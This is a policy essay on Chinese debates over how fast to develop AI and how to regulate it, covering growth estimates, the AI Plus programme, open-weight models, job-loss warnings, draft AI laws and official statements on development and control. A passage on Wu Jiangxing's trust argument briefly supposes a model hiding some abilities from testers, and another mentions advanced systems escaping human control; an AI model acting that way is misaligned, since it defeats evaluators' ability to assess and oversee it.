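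Lu Zhe, chief economist at the brokerage Soochow Securities, estimates AI's contribution to growth in two ways in Yicai's *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China’s GDP Growth* (2026). The first counts investment in AI and adjusts for AI-related imports, such as chips, because they are part of other countries' output. It gives 0.3 percentage points of growth in both 2025 and 2026. The second measures how much the AI industry raises output among its suppliers and customers. It gives about 0.4 points for 2025 and 0.4 to 0.5 for 2026, provided that the core industry grows by 20% to 30%. On these estimates, AI would supply roughly 6% to 11% of the growth the government wants this year.

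Both methods count spending and output, so a new data centre adds to growth even if few businesses later use it. Tencent's research institute argued similarly in September 2025 that much of the growth tied to AI came from investment and little from productivity gains. In preliminary research, Huang found no obvious evidence that AI had raised total factor productivity across the economy, though it had done so in some sectors, especially those that make AI tools and products. He compares this to the "Solow paradox", after the American economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Computers did raise productivity later, so Huang wants more research and still regards AI as a historic opportunity.

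Lu Zhe also cites a forecast that AI could add 3.5 percentage points to China's potential growth rate by 2035, at least seven times his own estimate for the present. He does not name the institutions that made the forecast or give their method.

Other economists accept that AI helps but doubt that it can solve China's main economic problems. Lu Ting, chief China economist at the Japanese bank Nomura, told reporters in June 2026 that AI could not offset low inflation and the property slump. *AI Drives Economic Growth But Its Impact Is Limited* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Lu credited AI with half of the 19% rise in exports that May, but said this came mainly from higher prices. Lu still sees China as well placed, partly because it generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States. Xu Chenggang, an economist based at Stanford University, argued in March 2024 that AI would do little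 for growth without reforms to revive property and consumption.

None of them calls for slower development, but their figures weaken the claim that China must avoid any delay. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual GDP growth, losing that entire contribution for six months would leave GDP about a quarter of one percent lower. The loss would be much greater only if early adopters gained a lasting advantage.

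### AI Plus and the case for adoption

The government's main programme for turning AI into growth is AI Plus. The State Council (2025) published it on 26 August 2025 and named six fields for AI: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It set goals for three dates:

- By 2027, more than 70% penetration of new-generation smart devices and AI agents.
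- By 2030, more than 90% penetration, with the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth.
- By 2035, a full transition to an intelligent economy and society.

The State Council did not define "penetration" when it set these targets, so a phone maker might help to meet them by selling phones with an AI assistant that owners never use. The January 2026 opinions on manufacturing are more specific. In CSET's translation, ministries want three to five general-purpose models in deep use in the sector, along with 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical applications.

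By the end of 2025, more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Xinhua also puts the core AI industry's value that year at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion). If that figure covers the same businesses as the 2030 goal that RAND reported, China has already passed the goal.

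Supporters of AI Plus believe that countries will compete mainly on how widely they use AI. Huang concedes that China trails the United States in original invention, but points out that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were not always those that made most of the inventions. He thinks China's advantage is its many practical settings in which to use new technology. Zhu Min, a former deputy managing director of the IMF, draws a similar contrast in *Economists call for closer Sino-US AI cooperation* (Wang, 2026). In his view, the United States is pursuing intelligence itself through large models and massive computing power, while China judges AI by what it does for the real economy and daily life. The American economist Michael Spence says in the same article that China has better plans for spreading AI than Western countries do, because Western countries talk about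 the problem and do nothing.

Widespread use may also improve the technology. Wang Jian, a CPPCC member who directs Zhejiang Lab and founded Alibaba's cloud business, expects AI to improve once it creates jobs and growth in more sectors. In China Daily's *China's AI development strategy focuses on societal impact and economic growth* (2026), he compares AI to paper and electricity, which led to many new products and occupations. The State Council likewise expects demand for new applications to prompt scientific breakthroughs.

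But adoption and frontier research are harder to separate than Zhu Min's contrast suggests. AI Plus also covers new model architectures and very large computing clusters. The South China Morning Post notes that the State Council stopped short of pursuing artificial general intelligence, but reads its attention to basic capabilities as a sign of ambitions well beyond immediate uses. A strategy based on adoption works best if a model slightly behind the leader can do most useful work, and would work badly if the leading model were much better and its owner refused to share it.

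For most of these economists, speed means getting AI into factories, offices and hospitals quickly. A government that shared their view could accept slower work on the most advanced models with little economic loss, as long as businesses could keep adopting existing ones. Lin does not treat American spending as an example to follow. He warned in November 2025 that the American AI boom showed clear signs of an asset bubble and that its bursting could cause a shock comparable to the 2008 financial crisis, according to Pekingnology's *Justin Yifu Lin warns U.S. AI bubble will burst in 5 years*.

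### Open-weight models as a way to compete from behind

A company with the second-best model will struggle to charge as much as the leader. If it releases the model with open weights, it gives up some revenue but gains users, who build products around the model. Those users also run it on their own chips, which helps a developer short of compute.

Chinese developers have won many users in this way. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, about 70% of derivative models (versions adapted by other developers) are now based on a Chinese model, according to an autumn 2026 episode of the Trivium China Podcast. The figure reflects the popularity of Chinese models with these developers but does not measure how much their makers earn. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, says on the podcast that open weights have become a geopolitical position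 for China.

Cai Fang, a labour economist and former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explains the strategy through DeepSeek. In the introduction to *New Trends in China's Employment*, Cai (2026) describes the company's approach as "small yet refined", with low costs and models fitted to practical uses. He likes a newspaper reader's comparison with Toyota, which changed the car industry by making reliable cars more cheaply. He also compares DeepSeek to David facing Goliath, because it relied on a different kind of strength from its larger rival's. Low cost and open weights are separate choices, but together they make a model easy to adopt.

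Officials have their own reasons to encourage open release. Under AI Plus, universities may count open-source contributions towards students' course credits and lecturers' professional recognition. The State Council also wants Chinese projects to gain international influence, and the ministries behind the manufacturing opinions aim for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem, in CSET's translation. At home, open models let small companies use AI without paying to train their own. They could also reduce duplicated work. In November 2023 Robin Li, chief executive of Baidu, called repeated development of basic models a tremendous waste of social resources, though Baidu makes such a model itself and would gain if other firms built on it.

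Open release lets competitors use the model too, and its developer cannot recall the copies if someone finds a dangerous use for it. Trivium suggests that a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open release. The approach also requires Chinese developers to stay fairly close to the leaders, because few people will build on a free model that is far worse than the alternatives.

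### Warnings about waste

Xi himself has questioned how local governments are pursuing AI. At a conference on urban policy in July 2025, he complained that officials always proposed the same few kinds of project: AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. He asked whether every province should be developing these industries. Fu cites Guangxi as an example of what Xi had in mind. The southern region has little importance to the national AI industry, but its Party secretary had said it "cannot be absent" from the sector.

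The planning agency soon followed Xi's lead. On 29 August 2025, three days after the State Council published AI Plus, the NDRC official Zhang Kailin promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" and said provinces should build on their own strengths. According to Fortune, policymakers wanted to avoid the overcapacity that had contributed to falling prices in industries such as electric vehicles. Lin's best example of leapfrogging is therefore also an example of the waste that planners fear, since China became a world leader in electric cars but built more capacity than it needed.

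Several experts had given similar warnings. Pan Helin, an economist on an advisory committee of the industry ministry, said that local governments were blindly supporting new industries with tax breaks and investment. Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, feared overcapacity and bad debts if every province did the same work. Wang Yong, vice-dean of Lin's own institute, said that some local governments considered it outdated to keep developing traditional industries.

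All of these objections are about waste. Xi and the NDRC want fewer redundant projects, and at the same briefing the NDRC promised more support for private companies that might become "dark horses", as DeepSeek had. Less local spending would not necessarily slow the best developers, since Huang says none of China's competitive AI companies owes its success to direct government investment. It could still slow data-centre construction, because local governments and investors may struggle to tell redundant data centres from those China will need later.

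Local governments have set ambitious targets despite the warnings. In July 2026 the Chongqing city government published *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), a five-year plan that repeats the national 90% target and sets a goal of building a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030. Chongqing's large manufacturing base may justify such a plan, but if weaker regions stay out of AI, the benefits will be concentrated in a few places. Lu Ting notes that large models and chip design and manufacturing are concentrated in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou and Shenzhen, which together have at most 7% of China's population, and he expects leading cities to take jobs from smaller ones.

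Some critics think the technology itself is overpraised. Mei Hong, a Peking University professor and former president of the China Computer Federation, says that AI's supporters exaggerate isolated successes and promise too much. In April 2025 Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the cyberspace regulator, said large models were still some way from being real production tools. Sun's position gives the remark some weight, but AI has changed a great deal since then. Fu calls such scepticism the prevailing consensus, but his evidence does not establish that. The survey he cites dates from March 2023, before any Chinese company had released a chatbot, and he acknowledges that some experts may have changed their minds.

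### Warnings about jobs

Shan Zhiguang, a researcher at the State Information Center, a think tank attached to the planning agency, warned in September 2025 that widespread lay-offs could cause social unrest. He wanted policymakers to weigh this danger against AI development, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Must Prevent Mass Job Cuts From AI, Policy Adviser Says* (2025). He mentioned a "robot tax", which some scholars have proposed to transfer companies' gains from AI to disadvantaged workers. Two months later, a researcher at another of the agency's think tanks wrote in Study Times, the Central Party School's newspaper, that AI's effect on employment was "real and substantial", according to Geopolitechs.

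Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing, lost his job along with about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Chan and Fu (2026), in *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders*, describe such experiences as increasingly common. But Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, thinks the main effect is that employers are creating fewer junior posts, rather than mass lay-offs (Caixin Global, *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs*, 2026).

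National unemployment figures do not show a sudden shock. Urban unemployment was 5.2% in September 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業*, a Taiwanese report. Among non-students aged 16 to 24 it was 18%, only 0.3 percentage points higher than a year earlier. Lin expects AI to create more jobs than it replaces. Xinhua cites a ninefold rise in advertisements for AI jobs on one recruitment platform, but that figure does not account for posts that employers have stopped filling.

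The argument that China needs AI because it is running out of workers can hold even when youth unemployment is high. A graduate looking for office work will not necessarily replace a retiring machinist. AI would help most if companies used it where workers are scarce, but they may find it cheaper to use it in the junior office jobs that graduates want.

Cai (2026) makes the most developed argument about why the market may go wrong. In *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*, which first appeared on the front page of Study Times in June 2026, he says companies profit at once when they replace workers but have less reason to invest in creating jobs, because that benefits society, often only in the long run. He wants the government to use laws, incentives and penalties to steer research towards AI that helps workers do more. He also proposes much more training and an unconditional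 basic pension for all older people.

Cai calls AI a strategic high ground that China must secure, and he does not ask the country to slow down. He worries that the technology is changing exponentially while policy stays much the same, and he wants policy to change faster. In his book he explains why training alone will not be enough. At first AI replaces less skilled work and creates jobs for people with better skills, so training helps. Later, AI that matches or surpasses people could replace workers whatever their skills, and they would need welfare that covers everyone. He cites an IMF index of AI preparedness on which China ranks 14th for digital infrastructure but only 37th for human capital and labour market policies.

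Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, comes closer to questioning speed. In Caixin Global's *Former Chinese Official Proposes ‘AI Tax’ to Buffer Job Shocks* (2026), she says governments should prioritize social safety nets over simply investing more in AI, and might fund them with a tax on companies that substitute AI for workers. Such a tax would make replacing workers more expensive, which would slow some uses of AI. Huang asks whether AI that replaces most workers would be worth pursuing, but he also thinks some damage to the job market is inevitable.

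In October 2026 the General Office of the State Council took up part of this argument in opinions addressed to every province and ministry. It called for caution over the scope, intensity and pace of AI use in labour-intensive industries, and for AI to be used first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. Some projects that could cause serious job losses must undergo an employment risk assessment during official review. The General Office also encouraged companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they would warn affected workers early and help them find other work.

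*China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) describes this as a shift from responding to lay-offs to limiting them in advance. Caixin's summary of the article adds that the government has not specified funding for the buffer periods, retraining or income support. The call for caution carries more authority than any economist's warning. It concerns speed as well as waste, but only the speed at which employers in certain industries adopt AI, and it does not limit how quickly developers train more capable models.

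## The argument that falling behind is the greatest security risk

Some Chinese economists, lawyers and policy advisers oppose strict rules for AI developers, and their most direct argument is national security. If heavy regulation let the United States pull further ahead, China would have to rely on foreign technology and would be open to foreign pressure. Those who make this argument consider such dependence more dangerous than the accidents the rules might prevent. Their slogan is "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (*bu fazhan shi zuida de bu anquan*). Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", people who use the slogan can weigh a country's weakness against a product's faults as though they were the same kind of danger.

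### Who has asked for lighter rules

Chen Changsheng, a deputy director at the State Council's Development Research Center, argued for light regulation at a Beijing seminar for researchers and science officials in autumn 2023, less than three months after the interim measures on generative AI took effect. Lo reports in *China should take lighter hand with AI to shore up investment* that Chen said that where people already understood AI to some degree, "we should first let it have its run". Regulators could then make small, quick adjustments as companies put the technology to use. He thought it pointless to wait for certainty about a new technology, because nobody would ever have it.

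Chen also wanted the government to open up its public data and leave most fields as open as possible. Lo reports that Chen hoped to encourage innovation and private investment at a time when China was looking for new sources of growth. But Chen was speaking of areas that people already understood. Even their developers do not fully understand how frontier models work, so his advice is a poor precedent for leaving them unregulated.

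Some CPPCC members warned against overregulation at the Two Sessions in March 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's success. *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (Cao, 2025) describes other members and deputies calling for more regulation to prevent abuse of the technology. One of them, the Shanghai lawyer Zhang Yi, expected AI to strongly boost new quality productive forces, but he also told China Daily that hacked AI systems could endanger public order and even national security. He wanted a security framework to be a priority.

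Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin and a CPPCC member, called AI an important arena of great-power competition. He also asked for "AI+ security", according to Global Times' *AI development calls for 'AI+ security'* (2025), and warned of data breaches, deepfake fraud and cyberattacks. His company would profit from such a policy, but his position shows that people who believe in great-power rivalry do not necessarily favor light regulation. They may want stricter rules for systems that foreigners could attack.

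Lawyers have joined the debate more recently. Nick Chan, an NPC deputy and lawyer from Hong Kong, said in March 2026 that some Chinese court cases had shown that AI development should not be overly restricted. According to *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026), he still wanted legislation so that courts would decide similar cases in the same way. In July 2026 Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the newspaper Legal Daily that AI legislation should emphasise encouraging innovation and remove obstacles to development. The whole security case has to be put together from different people's claims about growth, regulation and rivalry, because none of them made it in one speech.

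### The argument step by step

1. AI will largely decide which countries are strong, economically and militarily.
2. Safety rules cost developers money and time.
3. Foreign rivals do not bear the same costs.
4. A country that falls behind will depend on other countries' AI and will be exposed to their pressure and attacks.
5. Strict safety rules therefore make the country less secure.

The first step in the argument is a forecast. Its supporters can point to AI's range of civilian and military uses, but current estimates of AI's contribution to China's economic growth are modest, and nobody yet knows whether a lead in AI would last.

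The costs of regulation and the burdens on rivals can in principle be checked against evidence. *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (Yao, 2026) offers evidence on both sides. Yao Xu, secretary-general of a Fudan University centre on AI governance, told the magazine Southern People Weekly that the White House's March 2026 policy framework moved away from the Biden administration's "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI towards winning a race. He said it would also stop American states from making their own AI rules. The European Union has proposed looser limits on the use of training data. A Chinese critic of regulation could reasonably conclude that competitors are trying to reduce their regulatory costs.

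But Yao also says that American internet and AI companies grew fastest under Democratic presidents who favoured strong antitrust enforcement. If so, a country can regulate large technology companies without losing its lead, although antitrust cases impose a different burden from safety tests. Yao sees less difference between countries on liability. He says that none of them makes the developers of foundation models (general-purpose models that others build products on) bear unlimited responsibility for what happens later, and that most of the liability falls on the companies that offer the finished product.

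China's shortage of chips under US export controls supports the claim about dependence on foreign hardware, but the claim is less certain for models. A foreign company can cut off access to a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back an open-weight model that Chinese companies have already downloaded. China's exposure to attack also depends on how well it protects its own systems, and some safety rules would improve that protection.

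Whether falling behind is the greatest security risk depends on values as well as facts. Two officials could agree on every forecast and still disagree because one cares more about foreign coercion and the other about harm to Chinese users. They might also differ over how much growth to give up to avoid a small chance of an irreversible disaster.

Someone who accepts that falling behind would be the worst outcome need not oppose every rule, because a rule's merit also depends on how much it changes the likelihood of each danger. Suppose falling behind would do ten times as much harm as a serious AI accident. A rule that cut the chance of the accident by ten percentage points and raised the chance of falling behind by half a point would prevent twice as much expected harm as it caused. The slogan concerns only the size of the loss from falling behind and does not show that a given rule would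 make that loss much more likely.

Safety rules also differ in what they delay. Requiring AI companions to remind users to take a break after two hours has almost no effect on the training of frontier models, and filing requirements affect only the release of public services. The security argument would apply most strongly to a rule requiring companies to get a government licence before training a frontier model, which China does not have.

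### The dispute over a comprehensive law

The argument matters most for the comprehensive AI law that China has discussed for years, because a law would be harder to change than a ministry's rules. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 it replaced that item with a vaguer promise to work on legislation for AI's healthy development.

While the draft law was still on the agenda, legal scholars wrote their own versions. The best known are the Scholars' Draft and the Model Law 2.0, both from 2024. In *人工智能法*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) brought together eight specialists from seven institutions to discuss them. The journal's editors wrote that most academics now wanted faster legislation but still disagreed about its goals, structure and specific rules. The opening contribution argues that the law should give equal weight to safety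 and development.

A group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the Model Law, which would require developers to get a government licence for AI on a "negative list" of risky products and services but only to register anything else. Both drafts would also reduce or remove the legal liability of some open-source developers. These provisions partly address the fear of delay, because only a few products would have to wait for permission and companies could continue to release open models. But they create a new risk of delay for anything on the list, so much would depend on the list's length. In October 2026 Zhejiang University published another proposed law, according to a Caixin headline. Like the earlier drafts, it has no official standing.

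Official interest revived in 2026. During the Two Sessions in March, the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up its research on AI legislation that year, Caixin reports. On 11 May the State Council and the NPC's Standing Committee published their legislative plans. In the preface to its plan, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, but it did not include such a law among the 14 drafts it planned to submit to the Standing Committee, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).

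The Standing Committee was no more definite in its own plan. It asked the relevant bodies to press ahead with research and drafting and said it would schedule a review "depending on the circumstances" (quoted in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*, 2026). Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, also listed comprehensive AI legislation among the year's priorities, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

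On 3 November the NDRC official Wang Ruomeng said the main framework for AI regulation would include a comprehensive law, with separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. He also promised safety standards and ethical norms for every stage of an AI system's life. Three days later the Standing Committee ended its session without passing an AI law. It approved laws on subjects such as cross-border corruption and Antarctica and ratified the agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's November *Roundup* (2026). None of the officials' statements in 2026 gives a date for a first reading of an AI law.

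Lawmakers have meanwhile added AI provisions to other laws. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes such provisions, and in August the Standing Committee reviewed a draft Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's August *Roundup* (2026). This lets lawmakers address specific dangers without waiting for agreement on AI as a whole.

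The long delay in passing a comprehensive law is probably not a victory for people who want light regulation, because it leaves the cyberspace regulator with wide discretion to hold back a chatbot. A law might limit that discretion or exempt some researchers from it. Officials' preferred phrase, "healthy development", also suggests that they want a law that both promotes and restrains the industry. People can therefore want a law soon because it would make life easier for developers, or prefer ministry rules because they are quicker to tighten.

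### How the critics would regulate instead

Zhi wants a comprehensive law, but only once lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well existing rules work. Until then he would keep regulating particular uses of AI, because a broad law passed now might contain little more than vague principles. He told Legal Daily that the most urgent task for the next three to five years was to let data, algorithms and computing power circulate more freely, with clear rules on ownership and the use of training data. He would also let companies try new products in regulatory sandboxes, where officials relax some rules for a supervised trial.

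Zhi wants more than deregulation. He would eventually move the rules on filing, transparency and security assessments from ministry measures into higher-level legislation, which would give them more authority. He would also clarify how responsibility is divided among developers, providers and users. These changes might make it easier for companies to plan, but they would also make the requirements harder to avoid.

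Yao opposes an all-encompassing law more firmly, calling it "by no means the best path". He recommends "moving fast in small steps", which is close to what Chen proposed in 2023. He would adjust existing measures and make targeted changes where companies run into obstacles, such as the rules on sending data abroad. He also thinks it is time to discuss whether the filing procedure needs reform.

Yao's main evidence is Europe's experience with its data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Other countries began to copy it in 2016, but they often took three or four years to revise their own laws. By the time the new laws took effect, Europeans were already rethinking the original. This is a good reason to worry about fixing detailed rules in law while a technology is changing quickly. Yao also claims that Europe fell behind in digital competition from the moment its regulation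 took effect, which is less convincing. American companies dominated internet search and social networks before then, so the timing does not show that the regulation caused Europe's weakness.

Yao is cautious about legislation, but he does not support unrestricted development. He approves of filing before release and of ethics reviews, and he thinks China could try Europe's practice of setting stricter rules for riskier uses. In September 2025 he had written in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* that China wanted to benefit from rapid progress while guarding against "the risks of unchecked development".

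The economist Xue Zhaofeng raises an objection that would apply even if China had no foreign rivals. In Peking University's *What can be governed in AI and what won't be* (2025), first published in China Daily, he argues that some changes are too attractive for any regulator to stop. People give up privacy for convenience, employers and insurers want to distinguish between individuals more precisely, and almost everyone hands decisions to tools that save time. Citing the French economist Frédéric Bastiat's point that people want light, not candles, he says people want the results of routine mental work and will welcome a cheaper way to get them, even if some workers lose out.

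Xue would regulate only where the benefits exceed the costs. He sees a strong case for rules in medicine, infrastructure and public safety, where mistakes are dangerous, and supports watermarks and other ways of tracing AI-generated content. He would assign liability to whoever is best placed to prevent harm. His cost-benefit test is useful, but he overstates the limits of regulation. A government that cannot end the demand for personal data may still be able to reduce its use by penalizing misuse. His article also does not cover the risk that an advanced system might escape human control, so it gives little guidance on frontier models.

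*中國人工智能立法* (Sun, 2026), published in the June issue of the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, argues that "risk anxiety" should not dominate the AI law. Sun Xiaoxia, who directs an institute for digital law at Zhejiang University, separates an AI system's capability (*neng*), meaning what it can do and how fast, from its judgment (*zhi*), meaning its ability to reason, explain itself and correct its mistakes. Many current systems have much more capability than judgment. He thinks most of the danger arises when someone gives such a system a task (*shi*) that needs judgment, such as diagnosing a patient or helping to decide a court case.

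He would therefore match the rules to the task:

- In justice and education, human judgment should come before efficiency.
- In medicine, driving and military uses, capability and judgment should both meet strict safety standards.
- In finance and public administration, fairness, audits and proper procedure should come before efficiency.
- In media and industry, efficiency can come first as long as companies respect copyright, authenticity and workers' rights.

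Sun also wants rules to change as AI matures through four stages. The first is marked by weak capability and weak judgment, and the last combines capability with judgment. He criticises Europe's AI Act for classifying systems mainly by field of use, which he thinks may overregulate immature systems and later underregulate highly autonomous ones that work across several fields.

Because of that second concern, his essay supports light regulation less than his phrase about anxiety suggests. An AI agent that can act on its own in many fields but has unreliable judgment has the mismatch he considers most dangerous. A regulator who adopted his principle might impose stricter controls on frontier agents than China does now. The regulator would have trouble measuring judgment. Sun accepts that nobody can observe it directly and would infer it from tests of what a system can do, but a system might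 do well in the tests and still fail in an unfamiliar situation.

His argument about probability also needs correction. He says that people overestimate AI risk because they imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence all arriving together, when several events are usually less likely to happen together than any one of them alone. That is true, but a regulator also has to prepare for at least one of them happening, which is more likely than any particular one. If there were ten independent risks with a probability of 5% each, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 40%.

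### The reply that governance supports innovation

Many Chinese specialists reject the assumption that safety rules mainly hold developers back. Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua University's Schwarzman College, disagrees with the claim that AI is at too early a stage for rules. In a September article for Yicai, written after DeepSeek's rise, he says this view underestimates both the risks to society and the ways governance can guide a technology. His definition of governance includes research funding, public procurement and technical standards as well as restrictions, so a government can help developers and regulate them in the same policy.

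Yao says that clear limits reduce uncertainty for companies, because they learn what they may do as well as what they may not. Liang Zheng, another governance specialist at Tsinghua, told CGTN, the state's international broadcaster, in 2024 that developing AI is riskier for the industry when there is no red line. He also acknowledged companies' complaints that they were already moving slowly and that rules would slow them further. Clear rules would answer some of this complaint, but companies would still face uncertainty if officials could keep demanding more rounds of testing, as they can in filing.

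Public trust is another reason to regulate. Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, told Legal Daily that social protections would help to maintain public support for AI. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) says, in its English wording, that the law should set "clear safety red lines" while leaving room for experiments. Trust matters to a country that hopes to gain from widespread use of AI, because hospitals and factories will be slow to adopt tools they do not trust. But neither Dai nor Liang offers figures showing that regulation has made Chinese users more willing to adopt AI.

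Preventing accidents may be the better reason for safety controls. A group of AI ethics specialists wrote in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023) that controlling safety risks is meant to keep development steady, not to hinder it. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, uses the possibility of an AI "Chernobyl" to argue for a minimum level of safety. He would require transparency, safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems that still work when something fails. His affiliation does not make this the Party's position.

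An accident can cause the delay that opponents of regulation fear. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan in 2011, the Chinese government suspended approvals for new nuclear power stations in China. A serious AI accident might lead to a similar suspension, in which case a few weeks of testing could spare a developer a much longer interruption. Chinese rules would give only partial protection, however, because they cannot prevent an accident at an American company.

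Supporters of governance acknowledge that safety costs money. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, proposed in March 2024 that AI developers spend 10% of their funds on studying risk, according to Yicai's *10% of AI Budget Should Be Earmarked for Risk, Tsinghua Professor Says*. He thought the risks were still manageable but would increase rapidly as AI spread into physical and biological systems. His proposal would leave less money for making models more capable, at least in the short term.

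Xue Lan made a more awkward concession at the same forum, saying that misusing AI is cheap, while preventing its risks costs far more than the harm they might cause, according to the China Development Research Foundation's summary of the session (2024). Taken literally, that would be a reason to leave many of those risks alone. He also described a "common ignorance" in which companies do not know what worries the government most and officials do not know what dangers the technology may bring. Expensive rules written without that knowledge could easily miss the most important dangers.

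The case for governance is strongest for rules that test whether a system is reliable, resistant to attack and under human control. It is much weaker for the filing standard, which mostly concerns illegal and unhealthy content. Training a chatbot to refuse forbidden political questions does not make it a safer tool for a hospital, so that training needs some other justification.

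## The official position that development and control go together

China's leaders hold that the country can develop AI quickly and keep it under control. They tell officials to "coordinate development and security" (*tongchou fazhan he anquan*), which means pursuing growth and risk control at the same time. Xinhua reported that the official subject of the Politburo's April 2025 study session was strengthening both the development and the regulation of AI.

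Lawmakers have since included both development and control in the revised Cybersecurity Law. Article 20 commits the state to support research on algorithms, build computing infrastructure, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. Zhao Peng, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Huanqiu that the change reflects the official formula. But Article 20 describes what the state will do, so it gives companies no guidance on how to act when the two goals conflict.

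### What Xi and Ding said

Xi's most quoted remarks on the subject date from January 2026. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026), citing state media, reports that he told officials China was on the cusp of an "epoch-making major technological revolution" and ranked AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He also said China must not let AI "spiral out of control" and should prevent problems early. OODA Loop's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), summarising a South China Morning Post report, dates the "epoch-making" remark to 20 January, when Xi addressed ministers at the Central Party School.

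Neither phrase is in the text of the 20 January speech that the Party journal Qiushi published on 30 April. Xi says more mildly there that AI is changing how people produce, live, study and work but also brings hidden dangers, so officials must get better at using the opportunity and avoiding the risks. He calls security "the precondition of development", but he is talking about social stability and national security in general. Qiushi's editors may have cut the stronger remarks, or the reporters may have relied on a different account. The Qiushi text is the more reliable guide to what the Party wants its officials to study.

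Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership group, gave the best-known illustration of this formula at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. According to the official English account, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025), he said that a driver on an expressway "would not feel safe to step on the gas pedal" without knowing that the brake worked. *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao, 2025) quotes him in slightly different words with the same meaning, so the comparison is genuine. Ding made it in reply to a question from Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder, not in his prepared speech.

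In the same answer Ding said China would not "engage in excessive international competition". He warned that a disorderly contest between countries would become a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people fail to act on. He wanted the United Nations to play the central role in writing rules, as it had on nuclear safety and biosecurity. These remarks come closer to accepting a limit on speed than his comment about brakes does, but he did not say what China would do if other countries kept racing.

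Ding compares AI controls to good brakes, which allow a driver to go faster. The comparison is a good argument for building the controls early, but it doesn't show when to use them.

### Why control might help development

At a cybersecurity conference in Chengdu in January 2026, Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave a more practical reason for combining the two goals. Like the supporters of AI Plus, he expects the country that spreads AI most efficiently to win, and he sees lack of trust as the obstacle (Ma, 2026, *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*). Power companies, banks and government offices need to know how much damage a mistake could do and who would be liable.

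Wu's argument works best for faults that customers can see. A hospital will stop using a tool if it learns that the tool misreads scans, so the maker has good reason to fix the fault. But the hospital would probably not notice if a model hid some of its abilities from testers, and the victim of a cyberattack may never have been a customer of the company whose model the attacker used. In such cases the government needs a reason for control other than winning customers, and it may have to accept some delay.

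Yao calls the official approach "two hands, both strong". He would build security into research and design, tailor supervision to each use, and keep monitoring systems once they are running. Although he supports the approach, he concedes that balancing development and control is a challenge, because badly designed governance could stifle innovation.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a signed article in *China Cyberspace*, the cyberspace regulator's magazine. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* calls it Beijing's most senior and most detailed statement yet on AI security risks. The financial news site JRJ reproduces his list of dangers at length.

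1. Political security. Hostile groups can use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and turn people against the political system. Chen notes that China had more than 500 million users of AI products by June 2026.
2. Cyberattacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a new stage, in which attackers can find software flaws in bulk and link them into a complete attack. Complex hacking becomes cheaper and requires less skill.
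3. Leaks. Foreign spies use AI to gather secrets, and careless Chinese users type sensitive information into foreign products. Chen also mentions the open-source agents nicknamed "lobsters", which became a craze in early 2026 and which outsiders may be able to operate remotely.
4. Monopoly. Certain countries use trade blacklists, technology controls, industry standards and closed-source products to hold back other countries' technology.
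5. Social order. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can worsen bias, automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility, and laws often lag behind the technology.
6. War. Armies that use AI to observe, judge and strike more precisely will gain the initiative. Chen's example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

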